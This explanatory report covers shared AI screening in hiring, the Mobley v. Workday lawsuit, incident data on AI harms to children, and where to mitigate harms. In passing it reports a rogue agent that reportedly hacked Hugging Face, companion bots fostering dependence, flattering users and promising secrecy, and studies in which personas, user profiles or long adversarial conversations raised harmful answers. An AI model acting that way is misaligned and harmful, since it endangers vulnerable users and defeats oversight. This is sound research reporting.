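For hiring, Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, the systemic exclusion rate, which is the share of applicants whom no employer interviews. Suppose each of n employers interviews a quarter of the applicants. If the employers choose independently and at random, an applicant has a 0.75ⁿ chance of getting no interviews. If they all use the same ranking, the same quarter of applicants gets every interview.

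| Employers | Excluded, independent random choices | Excluded, one shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 75% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 75% |

Kim and colleagues ran a simulation to see where language models fall between these extremes. They chose 60 real résumés and 30 real job postings from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI scored how well each résumé fitted each job, from 1 to 10. In each simulated market, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the 15 applicants its model ranked highest.

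When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants (about 12 of the 60) still got no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, fewer than one would have been left out on average. Exclusion was somewhat higher when firms used only the newest models or only one company's models, but still much lower than when they all used the same model. The article's text gives the number of firms, while the chart's caption gives the number of distinct models. These descriptions do not quite match, because 20 random draws from 20 models would usually produce about 13 different ones.

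The 20% is not an error rate, because it can be reasonable for every firm to reject the same applicant. Only 20 of the 60 résumés came from the same field as the advertised job. If every firm had interviewed only those applicants, at least 40 people would have had no interviews, and many of those rejections would have been reasonable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable when an applicant is clearly a poor fit. Random selection is also an odd standard for employers, since it gives a good applicant no better chance than a bad one.

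Researchers would need a reliable judgment of each applicant's suitability to find out how many exclusions were mistakes. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairs of résumés and jobs by hand, then compared each model's scores with these ratings. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the ratings correlated at about 0.65. Subtracting the same rating from both models' scores may have inflated this correlation, as in Spiro's forecasting study.

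### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen hiring

A shared screening algorithm can exclude an applicant from every employer that uses it, and it can also lead those employers to hire worse candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the human judgments it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest available candidate on its list. A firm can use its own evaluators, who judge independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

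Suppose there are three candidates, two equally good and one poor. A firm's own evaluators rank the poor candidate first 10% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 70% of the time. For the algorithm, the figures are 4%, 25% and 71%. The table shows the chance that a firm hires the poor candidate.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
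| Its own evaluators | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| The algorithm | 9.4% | 14.5% |

Each firm reduces its own risk of hiring the poor candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 14.5% chance of hiring that candidate, compared with 14% if both used their own evaluators. The risk is higher because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on a list the other firm has already used, instead of getting a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates from its own evaluators.

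Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result, provided the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. This is not true of every more accurate algorithm, and one that was nearly always right would improve hiring. They measure welfare as the total value to the two employers of the people they hire. This measure does not count what happens to applicants, two of whom get jobs in every version of the example.

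### Shared data, shared models and commercial systems

Employers can reject the same people even if their screening software differs. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems with common components, such as training data or a foundation model, will fail the same people more often.

Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike on three datasets used to study fairness. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so checking only for group bias could miss much of it.

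Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, and the method of adaptation mattered a great deal. The researchers adapted the vision model CLIP and the language model RoBERTa to various tasks. Outcomes were consistently more alike when they trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Fine-tuning may overwrite some of what the systems had in common, as it seems to do with some social biases.

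Human recruiters also reject the same applicants, because they look for similar qualities and share prejudices. But their bias varies between employers, so an applicant could hope to find a fairer firm. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about interviews. That variation might shrink if many employers use the same screening supplier. Bommasani and colleagues also note that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, used the hiring company HireVue.

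Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a follow-up study of nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech. The study used 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In each group, all three systems failed together or succeeded together more often than the researchers' baseline predicted.

When one system improved, the systems as a group improved less than expected. Suppose three companies each use a different system, and 4% of people get a wrong result from all three. If one company fixes errors only for people whom a rival's system already gets right, its accuracy rises but the 4% stays the same.

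Difficult material may explain some of the joint failures, but a comparison with doctors suggests it does not explain all of them. On 656 images of skin conditions, three models had more uniform outcomes than the baseline for darker skin and slightly less uniform ones for lighter skin. Two dermatologists showed no such racial difference. The comparison is small, and the researchers did not know what data or models the commercial systems used, so they could not say whether shared components caused the failures. They also could not trace the effects on people's lives.

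### Whether shared screening leaves more people without work

The systemic exclusion rate is based on who gets interviews, not who gets jobs. If 20 firms with one vacancy each interview the same 15 people, at least five firms will have to consider lower-ranked applicants. Peng and Garg point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) that if the number of jobs stays the same, the number of people without one should too.

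Peng and Garg, who also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, argue that shared screening can benefit successful applicants. In their model, an applicant who gets one offer under a shared algorithm gets offers from every firm and can choose the most attractive job. With separate algorithms, the same person might get only one offer and have to accept it.

Kim and colleagues tested this prediction with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person, so half the applicants went unhired in every version. On average, those who were hired liked their jobs most when all firms used the same model and least when firms ranked applicants at random. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked applicants at random, people who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to be hired as those who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when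 all firms used the same model.

These gains in average job quality don't count applicants who got no job. Employers that ranked applicants at random did worst, followed by those that used a single, randomly chosen model. Employers did best with the newest models from different companies, because the models' greater accuracy more than made up for their similarity.

### Objections to monoculture, and the replies

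Hedden and Raghavan (2026) offer the fullest defence of shared screening in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They mostly consider an extreme case in which algorithms rank every candidate and make every hiring decision, because they think that if this is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result about worse hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the objection that more people are excluded when employers use similar screening (monoculture), largely because the number of jobs is the same. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the 2022 study of homogenization, argues that applicants also deserve a chance of human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the first screening is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

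Another form of the objection is that one shared algorithm might rank all members of a social group at the bottom, while many separate algorithms are unlikely to have the same extreme bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that every firm can reject a person without any firm ranking them last. Someone ranked second by every firm gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. Whether a shared algorithm is worse for a group therefore depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

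When every employer uses similar screening, the same people might stay unemployed year after year. This seems unlikely with a decent algorithm, which would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. But an algorithm that misreads a permanent feature, such as a disability, could keep making the same mistake about a person even as their qualifications improve.

The fixed number of jobs is a strong objection to the claim that shared screening must raise unemployment. It does not show that the right people get the jobs, and it applies only where places are limited. If every voice assistant fails to recognise someone's speech, nobody else gets better service as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, where judges who all used one ranking could give every prize to the same actor.

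They also consider whether monoculture gives applicants too little control over their prospects. If every employer uses the same score, practice and persistence may not help. They reply that the score can reflect education and other things people can change, and that rewarding extra applications favours those with time and money. The opposite worry is that applicants have too much control, because a single test is easier to game. But applicants could also game one firm's own test, and an algorithm that averaged many measures might be harder to fool.

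Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information. A shared ranking repeats mistakes that many independent judgments could correct. They agree that separate algorithms do better if each is as good as the shared one, but note that this advantage shrinks because real algorithms make correlated errors. Employers can also seek information that their rivals lack. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half of the best possible total value, and often much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds no apparent grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

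Hedden and Raghavan call a lack of exploration "perhaps the most compelling" objection. Suppose a capable worker does badly in a first job. If all employers share that record and always hire whoever looks best, they may never try the worker again and so never discover their mistake. Employers with separate records might give the worker another chance. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options. Over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to misidentify the better option than people in separate groups.

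Hiring limits the problem because only one firm can employ the top candidate, so the others have to try someone else. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms still did better than a shared one. But when the shared algorithm pooled all the firms' initial information, it led to better hires than the separate ones and identified the best candidates about equally well.

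Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling may be impractical. To reproduce the judgments of many hiring managers, a company would have to keep consulting them, which might defeat the purpose of automation. Their simulation also assumes that every firm learns how well its rivals' employees perform. An ordinary vendor's product might therefore have the weaknesses of a shared algorithm without the benefits of pooled information.

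### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California tests whether applicants can hold a vendor of screening software responsible for rejections by many employers. Workday's software collects and processes job applications, and the company says more than 11,500 organisations use it. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and got none. Four other applicants over 40 describe hundreds of applications with almost no interviews, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

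In July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024) reported. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. At this stage he only had to plausibly allege that Workday had treated them all under a common policy. Judge Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older people is a question with the same answer for all of them. A shared tool can therefore make a harm easier to challenge, which supports Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect.

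Workday lost two more rulings in 2026. In June, Judge Lin rejected its argument that California's discrimination laws do not cover non-Californians applying for jobs outside the state (Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether federal age discrimination law lets applicants challenge practices that unintentionally harm older people (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

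On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

| Point in dispute | What the applicants allege | What Workday argues |
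|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Workday's tools recommend some applicants and reject others | Employers decide whom to reject |
| Whether there is a common system | Workday's AI recommendation system affects them all | Two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and each customer chooses its settings |
| Whether the AI assessed them | The tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened them | There is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority |
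| Effect on older applicants | The system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage | The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages |

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday has confirmed that one feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it off. Many kinds of software could do this, so the description does not establish that the feature uses a large language model.

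Repeated rejection is weak evidence of a shared cause. If Mobley had a 2% chance of getting each job and the decisions were independent, he would have a 13% chance of being rejected from 100 jobs in a row. Among millions of applicants, many would be rejected that many times even if employers shared no algorithm.

Workday's counter-evidence is also weak. Workday says the applicants' statements describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a lawsuit because employers have rejected them, so their statements would probably describe rejection by both groups of employers even if the tools did harm. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants with similar qualifications fared at employers with and without each feature.

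Applicants can rarely start a comparison of employers' decisions themselves. Wiessner (2026) reports that few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring tools, partly because, experts say, applicants don't know when an employer uses one. Even an employer that audits its own screening sees only its own decisions, so it would not learn that the applicants it rejected were also rejected everywhere else.

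## Harms to children in 1,331 recorded incidents

Incident databases collect reports about many organisations' products, so they can show whether similar harms occur in different places. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three of these databases to study harm to people under 18. They conclude that most of the recorded harm involved how people deployed, governed or misused AI, and less often faults in the AI itself. If so, many of these harms would continue even if the models improved.

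### How the researchers gathered and coded the incidents

Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from a monitor kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Another 141 came from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. An incident qualified if AI played a material part in causing harm or a credible risk of harm, at least one affected person was a minor, and the report gave enough detail to classify the incident.

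The researchers gave each incident one code for the main failure and, where the reports had enough detail, one for harm to the child and one for harm to society. When an incident involved several failures, they coded the one closest to the harm and left the others out of the counts.

Two members of the team coded the incidents separately and then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their initial agreement was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By convention, firm conclusions require agreement above 0.8, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

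The data do not include the type of AI involved in each incident, so the counts cannot be used to work out how many incidents concern language models. Examples include a driverless taxi, a robot in a shopping centre, TikTok's video recommendations, image generators and chatbots. The failure most closely associated with chatbots, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", accounts for 146 incidents, or 11%. The language-model share could be higher or lower, because other human-like products can fall under this heading and some chatbot incidents fall under others. The published data include a link or short summary for each incident, so other researchers could count the language-model incidents.

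### Depiction, companionship and institutional use

Jiao and colleagues describe three recurring patterns, with a worked example of each. Only the second example involves a language model.

In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated among their peers. Jiao and colleagues coded the main failure as malicious use. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not protect them directly. Jiao and colleagues argue that controls on users cannot address this case, and they recommend that image generators verify the consent of the person depicted and restrict such images at the point of creation. But the users were also students, so an effective age check might have stopped some of them.

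In the companion example, a 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. The researchers coded the main failure as overreliance or misleading human-like design. They argue that such a relationship can do harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. They suggest evaluating whole sessions, giving guardians some oversight, and requiring the product to act on signs of self-harm.

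In the institutional example, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, but they consider the error ordinary and attribute the incident's severity to the response. They recommend that schools assess the consequences of a false alarm before installing such a system.

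### What the counts contain

The largest group of harms to individual children concerns their dignity and how AI depicts them, with 475 incidents, 447 of which involve sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Psychological harms account for 409 incidents, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Loss of autonomy accounts for 135, physical harm for 85 and privacy for 75. In 112 cases, the reports did not support assigning any category of individual harm.

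| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Largest category within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and human reliance | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% | Poor reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Hallucination was the main failure in only 47 incidents.

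The table probably understates the role of models. Coding each incident by the failure closest to the harm tends to pick out the people and organisations at the end of the chain. The Almendralejo case, for example, is coded as malicious use, although the researchers' proposed remedy is in the image generator. The largest category is also very broad. It covers AI that people introduce in ways that violate expectations about safety, age-appropriateness, supervision or consent, and almost any harm to a child violates one of these. Jiao and colleagues put Snapchat's My AI chatbot in this category because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but another coder might reasonably have blamed the model.

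The researchers recommend turning off intimate roleplay and similar features for minors by default, citing 146 incidents of overreliance and 398 of norm violation. They use the 447 sexual incidents to argue for consent checks for images. For schools and youth transport, they recommend child-specific tests before deployment, citing 298 incidents with wider effects on public safety. These counts include all recorded incidents in the relevant categories, some of which the remedies probably would not have prevented.

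### What "safe by benchmark" means

Developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to check whether a model's individual answers are safe. Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every such test and still do serious harm in a product that nobody has configured for children. Companion apps have safeguards, such as age ratings and content rules. But users can lie about their age, app-store ratings do not control what is said in a conversation, and checks on individual replies can miss a dependency that develops over weeks.

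This argument is plausible, but the incident data do not test it. The researchers did not record which models were involved or how they had scored on benchmarks, so their counts cannot show whether any model that harmed a child had passed them.

Some models also fail tests designed around children. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning failed 33.1% of the benchmark's child-safety prompts. On prompts about relationships with AI, the model fully adopted romantic or dependent personas. A benchmark can detect some of the behaviour that makes companion products risky, but it cannot measure how months of use affect a child.

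### How a companion product changes a model's behaviour

Experiments that change only a model's instructions or stored information can test whether product design is a separate cause of harm.

A companion app usually instructs its model to play a character. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave one model, Qwen 3 32B, 275 different roles and asked it harmful questions. They also measured how far each role moved the model's internal activity from its usual pattern as an assistant. When the activity stayed close to that pattern, harmful answers were very rare. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally distant, but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

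Memory can also weaken safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared AI agents that retrieved memories of a user with agents that also had the user's profile. Adding the profile raised the success rate of harmful requests by roughly another 7%, with the largest increases for self-harm and medical advice. A model may treat a dangerous request as more legitimate when it appears to reflect a personal need.

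The evidence on long conversations is mixed. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a character were initially more likely than ordinary models to answer harmful requests, but the difference shrank as the dialogue continued. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe replies became less common over long conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies. The effect of length may therefore depend on what the user is trying to get the model to do.

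Telling a model that it is talking to a teenager helps with some problems. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested models in simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17, which 12 clinicians helped design. A prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence cut failures on dependence from 54% to 15%. But the most dangerous failure remained common, as the models still did not respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. Developers can use such a prompt only if they know that the user is a child, which makes reliable age checks more important.

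*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested finished products and found that companion apps produced 1.6 to 4.8 times as many warning signs of harm as general-purpose models. In conversations with simulated adolescents who expressed suicidal thoughts, the apps averaged 10.6 such signs and the general-purpose models 4.2. Overall, the apps fully recognised a crisis 49.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the general-purpose models, and they often responded harmfully even when they recognised it. The apps may use different models as well as different designs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

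*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that harm from AI companions came mostly from supportive replies that echoed the user's feelings and made harmful beliefs or behaviour seem normal. These replies resemble the sycophancy of general chatbots, but a companion may give them every day to someone who regards it as a friend.

Users can feel guilt, obligation or grief toward an AI companion even when they know they are talking to an AI, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions. Users also described comfort and a chance to explore their identity, so removing a companion abruptly could itself cause distress.

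### Character.AI's record and bankruptcy

In late 2024, the mother of the 14-year-old sued Character.AI, alleging that it had sexually and emotionally abused her son and caused his death. Several other families also sued. Dupré (2026) reports on the technology site Futurism that the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. The settlements did not establish that the company caused the deaths or injuries. Jiao and colleagues' code for the boy's death is their own classification and has no legal force.

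Kentucky's lawsuit also claims that Character.AI failed to provide effective age verification, parental controls and content filters, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025 and eventually removed it. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that minors could still use other harmful features, including one that generated stories from scenarios they set up.

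*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character that posed as a therapist and promised testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". This single example does not show how often characters made such promises or whether children relied on them.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive. The service had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026, advertising brought in about $2.5 million, close to half of the company's $5.3 million in revenue.

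Advertising gives a company a reason to keep users talking, but each reply costs money to generate. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites $56.1 million in computing costs for the first eight months of 2026, which is about $7 million a month, or roughly 58 cents for each of 12 million users. Revenue in August was 44 cents per user. Longer conversations could therefore increase both advertising income and losses. These figures do not show that Character.AI designed its characters to make users dependent.

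Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the company's failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy does not prove that the product was harmful or that safety measures ruined the company.

To save money, the company stopped developing its own foundation models and began adapting open-weight ones. Comparing the same characters before and after this change could help separate the model's effect from the product's. The comparison would have to account for other changes, such as the restrictions on minors.

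The bankruptcy also created a privacy risk that did not depend on the model. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company sought to sell its platform along with conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those that users had written as minors.

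On 2 December, the company announced a buyer that had bid over $32 million and would continue to run the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. It does not mention chats that adult users wrote when they were minors. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

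### What incident records cannot show

Journalists, courts and campaigners are more likely to report a death or an arrest than a gradual loss of sleep or friends. The databases that Jiao and colleagues used also rely mainly on English-language sources, and none of the accounts comes directly from a child. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. A private harm may never enter a database if neither the family nor the company discloses it.

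A record may also describe something other than an injury to a particular child. OECD's *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* (2026) is an entry about a Common Sense Media report on several toys. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology. The entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, attributes direct harm to the toys but names no injured child.

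Several entries can stem from the same dataset or product. OECD's *Unauthorized Use of Brazilian Children's Photos for AI Training* (2024) concerns LAION-5B, a huge collection of images. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry, with 18 reports, about abuse material in the same collection. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but warn that databases may record related events separately and that one product can generate many incidents.

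Incident counts cannot show which product is riskier without figures for total use. Suppose one chatbot has 50 recorded incidents among 10 million young users, and another has five among 100,000. The second has a tenth as many incidents but ten times the rate, at 50 per million users instead of five. Similarly, wider use of AI and closer press attention could each have contributed to the sharp rise in recorded incidents after 2022.

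The records are also weak evidence of cause because they leave out children who used similar products without harm. If 80% of the chatbots children used had a human-like manner, about 80% of chatbot incidents would involve such a chatbot even if the manner made no difference. Incident reports seldom name the underlying model, so researchers usually cannot check whether two harmful products used the same one.

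The records can still show that certain kinds of harm occur in more than one setting. They can also reveal routes to harm that tests of a model would miss, such as when a child is harmed by an app that only classmates used. To measure how much a design feature contributes to harm, researchers would need to compare similar children who used the same model with and without that feature.

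## Where mitigation effort should go

When the same harm appears in many products, people can try to reduce it upstream, where a developer trains the foundation model, or downstream, where companies build products on the model and customers use them. The attraction of working upstream is that a developer could correct a model once and improve every product that runs on it. For that to be the better choice, four things would have to be true:

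- The cause of the harm is in the model, and the products share it.
- A correction survives when other companies adapt the model.
- The developer can foresee the uses in which the harm occurs.
- One correction costs less than many.

### How well the upstream case holds up

Products can share a cause of harm that no developer knows how to remove, as with prompt injection. Competing companies' models also share faults such as inventing sources and flattering users, so a fix by one developer, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, does not help its rivals' customers. Other causes lie outside the model. A better model will not keep children off a companion app that does not check its users' ages.

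Corrections to a model don't always survive adaptation. Reductions in social bias carried over in some experiments but not in others, and correcting an open-weight model does not change the copies people have already downloaded. Hopkins and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a company inherits a change it doesn't want. An update to a model can break a product that worked well with the old version, and the company may be unable to restore the lost behaviour by changing its own product, so it might have to find another supplier. They give the example of a healthcare app that summarises doctors' visits, whose maker fine-tunes another organisation's model on data from two hospitals. If the model's developer made it more reluctant to discuss drugs, the app might start leaving doses out of its summaries, and its maker might not know why.

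Fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in every product only if enough companies are affected. Suppose the developer could fix a fault for $2 million, or each affected company could fix it in its own product for $1,000. The developer's fix would save $3 million if 5,000 companies were affected, but would cost $1.5 million more than the separate fixes if only 500 were. The developer may also have little reason to pay, since most of the savings go to other companies.

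### Whether safety belongs to the model

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this limits what correcting a model can achieve. They think that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing. A fraudulent email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The same text could have come from a colleague. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could only be sure of preventing phishing emails by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work better because they target the attachments and links. Similarly, someone who wants to mislead voters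 can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias and prompt injection. They exclude people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from the argument, and agree that studying models makes sense there. An invented court case is an error no matter who asks about it, so a developer can train a model to invent fewer of them without knowing much about its users. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user intends. Nude images of adults are a harder case because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They consider refusing to make any such images a worthwhile sacrifice, unlike refusing to write emails.

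Agents have weakened the argument somewhat since 2024. A model that writes one email has little information about its purpose, but an agent that picks the target, writes the email and prepares the attachment has access to the whole plan. A careful attacker could still divide the work among several models. Agents can also do harm that no user asked for. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) refers to a rogue OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that is hard to describe as a customer misusing a safe tool.

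Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is reasonable, but it does not specify which measures belong where.

Leaving safety to the companies that know the context is also difficult in practice, because they often cannot inspect or change the model. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer service chatbot in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and specialist knowledge. Each can usually see and control only its own part. Publishing the model's parameters helps, but the software around an open model may still be closed.

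Some upstream measures leave the model unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a model can review an account's past requests, and hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's intentions than one does. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. When they wrote, companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how well this monitoring worked. Monitoring by hosts also cannot reach people who run a copy of a model on their own computers.

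### What downstream developers know and do

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed 86 others for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They found plenty of concern about failures but uneven efforts to prevent them.

Most of the mitigation effort came late in development. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures, but only five described looking into a model's background and three examining the content of datasets. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." In the survey, 96% of respondents rated checking a model's pretraining data as very or extremely important. Rating a check as important is easier than doing it, but the interviewees and survey respondents were different people, so the gap does not prove that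 developers neglect what they claim to value.

The quality of testing also varied. Some developers tried a few randomly chosen questions, while others combined automatic scores with human review. One developer of a speech recognition product for children in several rural areas worked with local organisations to record a wider range of accents. The original model's developer probably wouldn't have known which accents mattered.

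| Difficulty | Survey respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Suitable tests and benchmarks are missing | 85% |
| Too few staff | 83% |
| Risk policies are hard to interpret | 79% |
| Too little money or time | 74% |

Staff shortages and poor documentation of models and datasets had the highest average scores, both 4.26 out of 5. Upstream developers could improve documentation with little effort and without having to foresee every use. Policies could also be clearer. One interviewee's organisation banned any "untrusted third-party library" without properly defining "untrusted", so its developers sometimes decided for themselves.

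Collecting users' reports of failures was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Gao and colleagues also compared developers' concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database. Irresponsible or unintended use appeared in 31% of incidents, yet developers rated it the least important of their concerns. Its score was still high, at 4.21 out of 5. Many of the incidents involved image recognition, and the database depends on what people report.

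The interviewees may be more careful than most developers. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, and 13 took part. The team recruited five more from its own contacts and discarded two of the 18 interviews as unhelpful. The study also focused on general software, so it offers little evidence about suppliers of medical devices, who face stricter rules.

### A simple comparison

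A rough calculation can help someone choose between an upstream and a downstream fix:

harm prevented upstream = share of harm the fix removes × share of applications where it survives

harm prevented downstream = share of harm the fix removes × share of deployers who adopt it

Suppose a developer trains a model to invent fewer court cases. The training removes 60% of the harm in the 70% of applications where its effect persists, so it prevents 42% of the total. A program that checks every citation removes 90% of the harm for deployers who install it, but only 30% do, so it prevents 27%. These numbers are hypothetical, and different ones could reverse the result.

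| Assumptions | Upstream fix prevents | Downstream fix prevents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 42% | 27% |
| 47% of deployers install the checker | 42% | 42% |
| 70% of deployers install the checker | 42% | 63% |
| The training survives in only 40% of applications | 24% | 27% |

The checker prevents more harm than the upstream fix once more than about 47% of deployers install it (0.42 ÷ 0.9). A regulator that could make the checker compulsory might therefore prefer it, while one that could only recommend it might do better to press the developer for the upstream fix. The two can also be combined. If they work independently, together they prevent about 58% of the harm, because the checker catches some of what the training misses.

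The calculation treats every application as equally harmful. If the 30% of deployers who install the checker account for 60% of the harm, the checker prevents 54% of the total, and the downstream fix is the better one. The calculation also leaves out any harm that a fix causes. A model trained to avoid doubtful citations might omit a real case that would have won the client's appeal.

Another omission is that the fix itself may be faulty. Suppose 100 companies each write their own filter, and each has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake. About five will probably have a faulty filter. If they all rely on one upstream filter with the same 5% chance of a serious mistake, the expected number of faulty products is still five, but the likely outcomes are none or all 100. People might notice a fault sooner if it affects every product, and a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw the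 filter quickly.

Good figures for such a calculation are scarce. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

### Testing whole applications

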